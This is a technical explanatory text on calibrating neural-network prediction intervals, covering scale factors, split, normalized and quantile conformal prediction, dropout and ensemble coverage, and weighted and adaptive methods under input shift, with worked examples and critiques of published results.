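| Errors | Normal interval, coverage (width) | Calibration interval, coverage (width) |
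|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant spread | 91.6% (4.27) | 95.1% (4.66) |
| Student-t, constant spread | 92.1% (5.27) | 95.1% (6.34) |
| Skew-normal, constant spread | 92.3% (4.83) | 95.4% (4.52) |
| Normal, varying spread | 94.4% (9.05) | 96.1% (8.58) |
| Student-t, varying spread | 93.8% (10.58) | 95.9% (11.58) |
| Skew-normal, varying spread | 96.6% (11.86) | 95.8% (8.78) |

In the first row, the normal interval assumed the correct error distribution, so its undercoverage comes from errors in the estimated mean and variance. With skewed errors, the calibration interval was narrower than the normal interval and its coverage was closer to 95%. Larger networks did worse. With 50 units per layer and normal errors, the normal interval covered 88.7%, while the calibration interval covered 96.8% but was about 50% wider than the ideal width of 3.92.

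Reaching 95% coverage was harder on real data. With 195 training records on white wine, the intervals without step 5 covered 89% to 93% of 3,763 test wines, depending on the number of grid values. With step 5, networks of the same size reached 95% only with a grid of five values, and the intervals then averaged 4.9 points wide on a quality scale of 0 to 10. Wu and Politis picked the best grid by its results on the test wines, so its 95.8% coverage is probably optimistic.

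### When the new assumption is wrong too

Replacing a normal output distribution with another shape can make coverage worse. If the outcomes are exponential with mean 1, the best-fitting Laplace distribution has its location at the median, 0.69, and a scale of 0.69. Its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 2.8 and covers 93.7% of outcomes, while the normal interval covers 94.8%. Both intervals miss only high outcomes. If the outcomes are normal, the Laplace interval covers 98.3% and is 22% wider than it needs to be. A Student-t output is safer in that case because its degrees of freedom can increase, which brings it closer to a normal distribution.

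On the concrete-strength data, *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* found that none of the three output types (Gaussian, Student-t and quantile) consistently reached 90% coverage over 20 runs. The paper attributes this to the distribution of the data, but quantile outputs assume no distribution and never reached 90% at any network size. Overfitting to the 824 training records is a likelier cause, and changing the output type would not fix it.

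Repairs to the output shape or the noise variance also don't protect against inputs unlike the training data. In a one-dimensional example from Yi and Bessa, a network that had learned only the mean and the noise variance was overconfident beyond the range of the training inputs, because it had no model variance to widen the interval there. Their method adds a Bayesian network to supply that variance.

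## Repairs that adjust the interval on held-out data

The repairs in the last section retrain a network or change its outputs, but the ones in this section leave the trained network unchanged. They compare its predictions with the outcomes in a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training, and then widen or narrow the intervals to match. The simplest repair estimates one number from this set. Conformal prediction takes little more work and guarantees marginal coverage.

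### One scale factor for the standard deviation

If a network's predicted standard deviations are all too small by the same proportion, multiplying them by one factor $k$ corrects them. Let $e_i$ be the prediction error on calibration record $i$ and $s_i$ the predicted standard deviation. The factor that minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{s_i^2}}$$

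This factor matches the predicted variance to the squared error on average, but it doesn't necessarily give the right coverage. The forest-biomass networks in the last section had standardised errors with a standard deviation of 1.76, although 71.4% of outcomes already lay within one predicted standard deviation. Multiplying by 1.76 would widen intervals that were already slightly too wide at that level. Someone who needs 95% intervals should use the 95th percentile of $|e_i|/s_i$ in place of 1.96.

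Using a single factor also means assuming that the shortfall is the same everywhere. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested this on a published five-member ensemble that simulates a walking robot in steps of 0.02 seconds. To cover 68% of outcomes, the standard deviation of the members' predictions had to be multiplied by 6.6 one step ahead, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368. One reason is that the software feeds the average prediction back to every member at each step, so the members' disagreement does not build up as their errors do. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

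Singh then fitted a separate factor for each forecast length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on a tenth. Coverage of the one-standard-deviation intervals was within ten percentage points of 68% at every length. The two-standard-deviation intervals covered only 84% at 100 steps, compared with 95% for a normal distribution, because the robot's errors had heavy tails. These tails were heavier than those of a Laplace distribution, for which a factor that gave 68% at one standard deviation would give 90% at two. When Singh trained other models and tested them on unseen episodes, the factors gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 checks.

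Scaling is also a poor substitute for a missing noise variance. Suppose the power plant's noise has a standard deviation of 4 MW, and an ensemble's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 MW in half the hours and 1.5 MW in the other half. If the disagreement correctly measures the model variance, the right 95% intervals are ± 7.9 MW and ± 8.4 MW. Scaling the disagreement until overall coverage reaches 95% gives ± 6.6 MW and ± 19.9 MW, which cover 90% and 100% of outcomes. The noise variance should therefore be added to the model variance before scaling.

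### Remapping the probability levels

A scale factor can't correct a lopsided distribution. In 2018, Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a more flexible adjustment for regression, which learns what each predicted probability level means in practice:

1. For each calibration record, compute the probability integral transform $u_i=F_i(y_i)$.
2. For any level $p$, let $R(p)$ be the share of the $u_i$ that are at most $p$, smoothed into a rising curve if necessary.
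3. Find the levels $a$ and $b$ at which $R(a)=0.025$ and $R(b)=0.975$.
4. For a new input, use the predicted quantiles at levels $a$ and $b$ as the bounds.

With 200 calibration records, $a$ is the fifth smallest $u_i$ and $b$ is the 195th smallest. If $a = 0.004$ and $b = 0.990$, the interval for a normal predictive distribution runs from 2.65 standard deviations below the mean to 2.33 above it.

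The same remapping applies to every input, so the distribution can be right on average but wrong for hot or cool hours. Each bound at the 95% level also depends on about five records. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of sorting but accounts for the size of the calibration set.

### Split conformal prediction

Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik introduced conformal prediction in 1998, and Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed the split version, the one most people use with neural networks, in 2002. For a miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05 for a 95% interval, the steps are:

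1. Train the network on one part of the data and keep $n$ records for calibration.
2. Compute a score for each calibration record. The simplest is the absolute error, $S_i=|y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)|$.
3. Compute the rank $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, rounding up, and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest score.
4. For a new input, report $\hat\mu(x)\pm\hat q$.

With 200 calibration records and 90% nominal coverage, $201\times0.9=180.9$, which rounds up to $k=181$. If the 181st smallest absolute error at the power plant is 6.8 MW, a prediction of 455 MW gets an interval from 448.2 to 461.8 MW. The intervals for all other hours are also ± 6.8 MW around the prediction.

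The theorem behind the method requires the calibration records and the new record to be exchangeable: every order of them must be equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one population. Under this assumption,

$$1-\alpha\;\le\; P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit also needs the scores to have no ties.

The proof uses ranks, like the earlier calculation for a further ensemble member. The $n$ calibration records and the new record are exchangeable, and the network was fitted without them, so their scores are exchangeable too. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$. The outcome falls inside the interval exactly when the new score's rank is at most $k$, which has probability $k/(n+1)$. Since $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, this probability is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by less than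 $1/(n+1)$.

In the example, the probability is 181/201, or 90.05%. The argument does not depend on the shape of the noise or the quality of the network, so a bad network still gets 90% coverage, but with wide intervals.

The 90.05% is an average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. For continuous scores, the coverage that one calibration set produces on future records follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its standard deviation in the example is

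$$\sqrt{\frac{181\times20}{201^2\times202}}=0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets of this size give a true coverage between 86% and 94%.

| Calibration records | Average coverage at nominal 90% | Standard deviation | Average coverage at nominal 95% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 95.0% | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 95.0% | 2.1 points |
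| 200 | 90.05% | 2.1 points | 95.0% | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 95.0% | 0.7 points |

A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 held-out records. With 18, the rank $k$ is 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the interval is infinite.

For the walking robot, Singh treats whole episodes, rather than time steps, as the exchangeable units. A 90% interval then needs at least 9 calibration episodes and a 95% interval at least 19, however many time steps each episode contains.

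### Dividing the errors by the predicted spread

Normalized conformal prediction lets the width vary between inputs. It divides each error by a measure of difficulty $u(x)$, such as the standard deviation of the dropout passes or ensemble members:

$$S_i=\frac{|y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)|}{u(x_i)},\qquad C(x)=\hat\mu(x)\pm\hat q\,u(x)$$

The guarantee still holds, because $u$ is computed the same way for calibration and new records. Dividing by $u(x)$ changes only how the misses and the width are distributed across inputs, so it helps only if $u(x)$ is larger where the errors are larger.

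The standard deviation of five networks' predictions is a noisy measure of uncertainty even when the networks are good. Suppose the errors are normal with the same spread at every input and the networks' disagreement varies only by chance. Dividing the errors by the disagreement then makes the 90% intervals 22% wider on average than a constant-width interval. Where the disagreement is at its fifth percentile, the interval covers only 63% of outcomes. Dividing by the total standard deviation, which includes the noise variance, avoids most of this problem because the noise variance keeps $u(x)$ from falling close to zero.

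Schweizer and colleagues compared combinations of networks and scores at a nominal 90%, on two artificial series and six collections of real time series. They ranked the results by the interval score with an extra penalty for clear undercoverage. On an artificial wave whose noise grew with its height, the widths of the dropout intervals followed the network's sensitivity to the mask rather than the noise. Intervals around a network that predicts quantiles scored about 0.60, better than the 0.67 to 0.73 for constant-width intervals. On solar-power data, which contain many values near zero, quantile networks with adaptive scores had interval scores of 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the constant-width version. On one weekly series, scores that used the dropout spread produced intervals that undercovered because the spread did not match the errors.

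One recommendation is to keep the combinations of settings with acceptable coverage, then choose the one with the lowest score. Like any other tuning, that choice needs validation data.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Networks that predict the two bounds directly, with the pinball loss, can undercover when they overfit. Conformalized quantile regression moves the bounds $L(x)$ and $U(x)$ by an amount learned from the calibration set. Its score is

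$$S_i=\max\{L(x_i)-y_i,\;\; y_i-U(x_i)\}$$

which is positive if the outcome is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. With $\hat q$ again the $k$-th smallest score, the adjusted interval runs from $L(x)-\hat q$ to $U(x)+\hat q$. A positive $\hat q$ widens every interval. If the network's intervals were too wide, $\hat q$ is negative and narrows them.

Suppose a quantile network for the power plant predicts 448 to 460 MW and the score at rank $k$ is 1.5 MW. The adjusted interval is 446.5 to 461.5 MW. An hour with a predicted range of 440 to 470 MW also gains 1.5 MW at each end, so the adjustment keeps the differences in width between hours that the network learned.

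Moving both bounds by the same amount fixes their combined coverage, but the misses may still fall mostly on one side. Someone who cares about only one bound can calibrate each bound separately. For a 95% interval, each bound then has a target miss rate of 2.5%, and with 200 held-out records the cut-off for each is its 196th smallest score. Separate calibration usually makes the interval slightly wider.

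### Conformalized Monte Carlo dropout

Searching for a different quantile level can repair a dropout interval. Nava, Johny and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization*, take the quantiles of the dropout passes at levels $t/2$ and $1-t/2$, try a series of values of $t$ on the calibration set, and keep the one that reaches the target coverage. Smaller values of $t$ give wider intervals that contain the narrower ones. The level can change later without retraining, whereas a quantile network normally has to learn new bounds.

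They tested the method at a nominal 80% on five public datasets. Each of 20 repeats drew 1,000 records at random and used 562 for training, 188 for calibration and 250 for testing. Each cell shows coverage, then average width:

| Dataset | Dropout alone | Conformalized dropout | Constant-width conformal | Conformalized quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 67% (0.61) | 81% (0.84) | 87% (1.05) | 81% (0.76) |
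| Graphics-processor run times | 53% (0.52) | 77% (0.93) | 85% (0.65) | 80% (0.74) |
| Superconductors | 45% (0.45) | 80% (1.09) | 79% (1.12) | 81% (1.00) |
| Blog comments | 50% (0.30) | 80% (0.64) | 83% (0.32) | 81% (0.51) |
| News popularity | 68% (0.45) | 81% (0.62) | 83% (0.91) | 74% (0.35) |

The search repaired most of the undercoverage, but varying the widths did not always help. On the run times, constant-width intervals were 30% narrower than the variable-width ones and covered more, and on the blog data they were half as wide. Dropout's spread evidently predicted the errors poorly there.

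Some of the constant-width intervals have suspiciously high coverage. With 188 calibration records, coverage should average 80.4%, and if the 3-point spread that Nava and colleagues report is the standard deviation over the 20 repeats, chance would move that average by less than a point. The 87% coverage on concrete therefore suggests that their software differs from the standard procedure, which makes the comparison of widths less reliable.

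The search also can't go beyond the lowest and highest dropout passes. For the superconductors, the intervals had to become 2.4 times as wide. If the passes were normally distributed, the bounds would have to be about 3.1 standard deviations from the centre, but the extremes of 100 passes typically lie 2.5 away. The method needs many passes when dropout is far too narrow, and sometimes no practical number is enough. Kompa and colleagues measured 43% coverage on the power-plant data with 200 passes. If the passes and errors were normal, even the full range of those passes would have covered only about 58%. Adding noise variance, or multiplying the spread as normalized conformal prediction does, can widen the intervals beyond that range.

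### Four intervals for one heat simulation

In June 2026, Michael Chin compared uncorrected and conformal intervals on a neural operator, a network that takes a whole input field and predicts the whole solution of a physical equation. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* describes the test. The network had 33.7 million weights and predicted the temperature at each point of a 32 × 32 grid over a computer chip, given the heat source, the conductivity and the cooling. Chin used 800 simulations for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. The dropout rate was 0.05, with 50 passes per prediction, and the ensemble had five members. The target was 90%:

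| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, ± 2 standard deviations | 77.2% | 0.021 |
| Five-member ensemble, ± 2 standard deviations | 52.4% | 0.013 |
| Constant-width conformal | 88.9% | 0.019 |
| Conformal, errors divided by the dropout spread | 89.1% | 0.019 |

Two standard deviations should cover about 95% of a normal distribution, so the first two methods fell 18 and 43 points short of their nominal level. Their coverage differs from the 25% for dropout and 68% for an ensemble that Chin measured at the same settings in tests that varied the dropout rate and ensemble size. Those tests probably used smaller networks, since Chin remarks that dropout covered much better at full scale.

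The conformal intervals also came close to their target coverage at other levels. With the dropout spread as the divisor, coverage was 82.1% at a nominal 80%, 94.3% at 95% and 98.8% at 99%.

Chin attributes a coverage shortfall of about one point at the 90% level to a theorem that lets coverage fall $1/(n+1)$ below the target. In the standard theorem for split conformal prediction, that term instead limits how far coverage can rise above the target. But Chin pooled the errors from all grid points, and errors within a simulation are correlated. If we treat whole simulations as the exchangeable units, the pooled method guarantees average coverage of about 89.6%. Ordinary variation between sets of 200 and 100 simulations can account for the rest of the shortfall.

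The published widths are hard to reconcile with the coverage figures. The normalized intervals are the dropout intervals multiplied by a constant, so if they are narrower on average, they should cover less, but their coverage is 12 points higher. The two methods may have used different centres, or Chin may have calculated one of the widths differently. The table is therefore good evidence about coverage but weak evidence about which method gives narrower intervals.

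Chin also splits the uncertainty into 68% model variance and 32% noise. The temperatures came from a numerical solver, so they contain no measurement noise. The supposed noise is the ensemble's variance minus the dropout variance, and both estimate model variance. The first three intervals leave out noise variance, which is fine for solver output. With measured temperatures, the uncorrected intervals would cover even less, while the conformal intervals would widen to include the noise.

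For safety decisions, Chin suggests that if the upper bound of a 90% interval stays below a temperature limit, the true temperature will exceed the limit less than 10% of the time. That holds on average over grid points but may not hold at the hottest point, which matters most for a battery or a chip. Chin's correction divides the 10% miss rate among the 1,024 points, but the resulting intervals would be infinite with fewer than 10,239 calibration simulations. It is more practical to score each simulation by its largest error anywhere on the grid. The 181st smallest of 200 such scores then gives a band that contains the whole temperature field with 90.05% probability.

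### Whether more members would mend the ensemble

If errors are normal, even an unlimited number of members would raise coverage from 52.4% to only about 60%, although Chin concludes from the 52.4% that ensembles need many more members for reliable coverage. If the true temperature behaved like one more member's prediction, five members would give 82% to 86% coverage at two standard deviations, depending on whether the software divides by 5 or by 4 when calculating the standard deviation. For coverage to be 52.4%, the true values must typically lie more than twice as far from the members' average as another member's prediction would. Shared errors are the likeliest explanation for the shortfall that more members would not fix, as in Chin's tests of ensemble size.

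Chavare found a similar failure in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* and recommends recalibrating such ensembles before using them in design decisions. *Conformalized-KANs* (2025) tested ensembles of three to seven Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The ensembles fell short of 95% coverage, while conformal versions had wider intervals and came close to 95%.

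Drawing more samples from one trained model takes less compute than training more networks, and it raises coverage a little. In *PathFM* (2026), a forecasting model's 80% intervals covered four points more with 1,024 draws than with 32. The expected gain from sampling alone is nearly five points, because the 10% and 90% quantiles of 32 draws lie slightly too close together. With 512 draws, the model's 90% intervals still covered only 86.5%. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) found no consistent difference in coverage between 4, 8 and 16 members.

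### Coverage within groups

The conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases, so misses can concentrate in the cases that matter most. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026) gives an example from nuclear engineering, where networks predict how readily neutrons react with a material. Strong absorption can shield the inside of a material from neutrons at some energies. At nominal levels of 95% and 99%, conformal intervals overcovered where this shielding was weak and undercovered where it was strong. This happened both with constant-width intervals and with normalized intervals, whose width scales with a measure of difficulty.

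If the important groups are known in advance, an engineer can calibrate each one separately. Dewolf's *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* covers this method under the name Mondrian conformal prediction. The theorem then applies within each group, but the table of calibration sizes must be read with the number of records in that group. Splitting 200 records evenly into ten groups leaves 20 in each, which is just enough for a finite 95% interval, but a group's true coverage will typically be several points away from 95%.

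### Labelled data lost to calibration

A calibration set leaves fewer records for training, as does holding out data to fit the variance. CV+ avoids this the same way cross-fitting does, by computing each record's error with a network trained on the other parts of the data. It requires several rounds of training, and its guarantee is weaker. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% are guaranteed only about 80%, although their coverage is usually close to 90% in practice.

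An ensemble trained on random resamples of the records can be calibrated without a separate calibration set, because each network leaves some records out of its training. Schweizer and colleagues describe EnbPI, a time-series method that predicts each record using only the networks that did not train on it.

### When the inputs shift

Exchangeability fails if new records differ systematically from the calibration records, for example because the climate has warmed or a sensor has drifted. In October 2025, Amitesh Badkul and Lei Xie tested intervals under one such shift in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*. They trained networks to predict how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, using 350,400 measured pairs. The test molecules had core structures, called scaffolds, that did not occur in the training or calibration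 data.

| Method, nominal 90% | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 50 passes | 16% | 0.37 |
| Disagreement among four sub-networks | 48% | 1.49 |
| Constant-width conformal | 91% | 3.97 |
| Conformal, errors divided by that disagreement | 91% | 4.03 |

The outcome is on a logarithmic scale, so the upper bound is 2.3 times the lower one at a width of 0.37 and more than 9,000 times the lower one at a width of 3.97. The conformal intervals are wide enough to reflect the error, but they don't narrow down a molecule's strength very much.

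The dropout intervals covered only 16%, probably in large part because they reflected the spread of the network's predictions and left out the noise in laboratory measurements. Badkul and Xie give no dropout result for a random split, but they do give one for the sub-networks. Intervals based on the sub-networks' disagreement covered 52% on a random split and 48% on new scaffolds, so most of their undercoverage was present without the shift in inputs that people often blame for such figures.

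Dropout's uncertainty estimates were better at ranking predictions by error than at covering the outcomes. When Badkul and Xie discarded the most uncertain predictions first, the error on the remaining predictions fell almost as fast for dropout as for the best method. Singh also found good ranking but poor coverage for the robot ensemble, whose disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its errors at 100 steps. In such cases, even if the spread is useless as an interval, conformal prediction may be able to use it as a divisor for the held-out errors.

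Conformal coverage stayed at 91% on the new scaffolds, although Badkul and Xie acknowledge that the theorem did not guarantee this. The errors there were evidently about as large as on the calibration molecules. This was not the case for the daily pedestrian counts that Schweizer and colleagues studied, where the test data included the COVID-19 period and coverage became erratic for every type of network. In their artificial example, the last part of a smooth wave contained two new components that were absent from training and calibration. Constant-width intervals undercovered, and no interval based on quantile regression reached acceptable coverage. Some dropout-based intervals did, because the dropout spread happened to grow in the new region. This growth is not reliable, since Djupskås and colleagues measured dropout bands that stayed flat across a gap in the data.

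#### Weighted conformal prediction

If only the mix of inputs changes, weighting the calibration records can restore the guarantee. Each record gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{how common input } x \text{ is among the new records}}{\text{how common it is among the calibration records}}$$

and $\hat q$ becomes the score at which the running total of the weights, including the new record's own, reaches 95%.

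In the power plant example, the noise standard deviation is 3.0 MW in cool hours and 4.6 MW in hot ones. If 80% of the calibration hours were cool, an unweighted 95% interval is about ± 6.7 MW. If half of all future hours are hot, that interval covers only 91.5% of them. Weighting cool hours by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hot hours by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 widens the interval to ± 7.8 MW, which covers 95%. After weighting, the 200 calibration records are only about as informative as 128 equally weighted ones.

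Weighting does not help if the plant has changed, so that the same weather now gives a different output. It also cannot produce a finite interval with guaranteed coverage for an hour at 42 °C if no calibration hour was that hot. With many inputs, the weights are hard to estimate, and errors in them affect the coverage.

#### Adaptive conformal prediction

When outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, the interval can learn from its own misses. Schweizer and colleagues replaced the oldest calibration score with the newest after each outcome and recomputed $\hat q$. A method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 adjusts the miss rate instead:

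$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to build the interval at time $t$, $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ changes. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one outcome in 20 is a miss.

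This rule controls the long-run miss rate without assuming exchangeability. After $T$ outcomes, starting from $\alpha_1=0.05$, the share of misses is within $96/T$ of 5% at this adjustment speed, which is almost ten percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and about one point after 10,000. Faster adjustment tightens this bound but makes the interval widths less stable. The rule reacts only after misses, so it suits hourly power forecasts better than a single decision about a new design.

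Nava and colleagues use their network to search for the product with the best predicted properties, and they note that this search changes the distribution of inputs. The chosen design sometimes scores well because the network has overestimated it, and a calibration set of ordinary past designs does not reflect that selection. They keep the search within ranges set by the user and expect dropout to widen its intervals for unfamiliar designs. Checking the intervals against measured outcomes for earlier designs proposed by the same search would be more direct.
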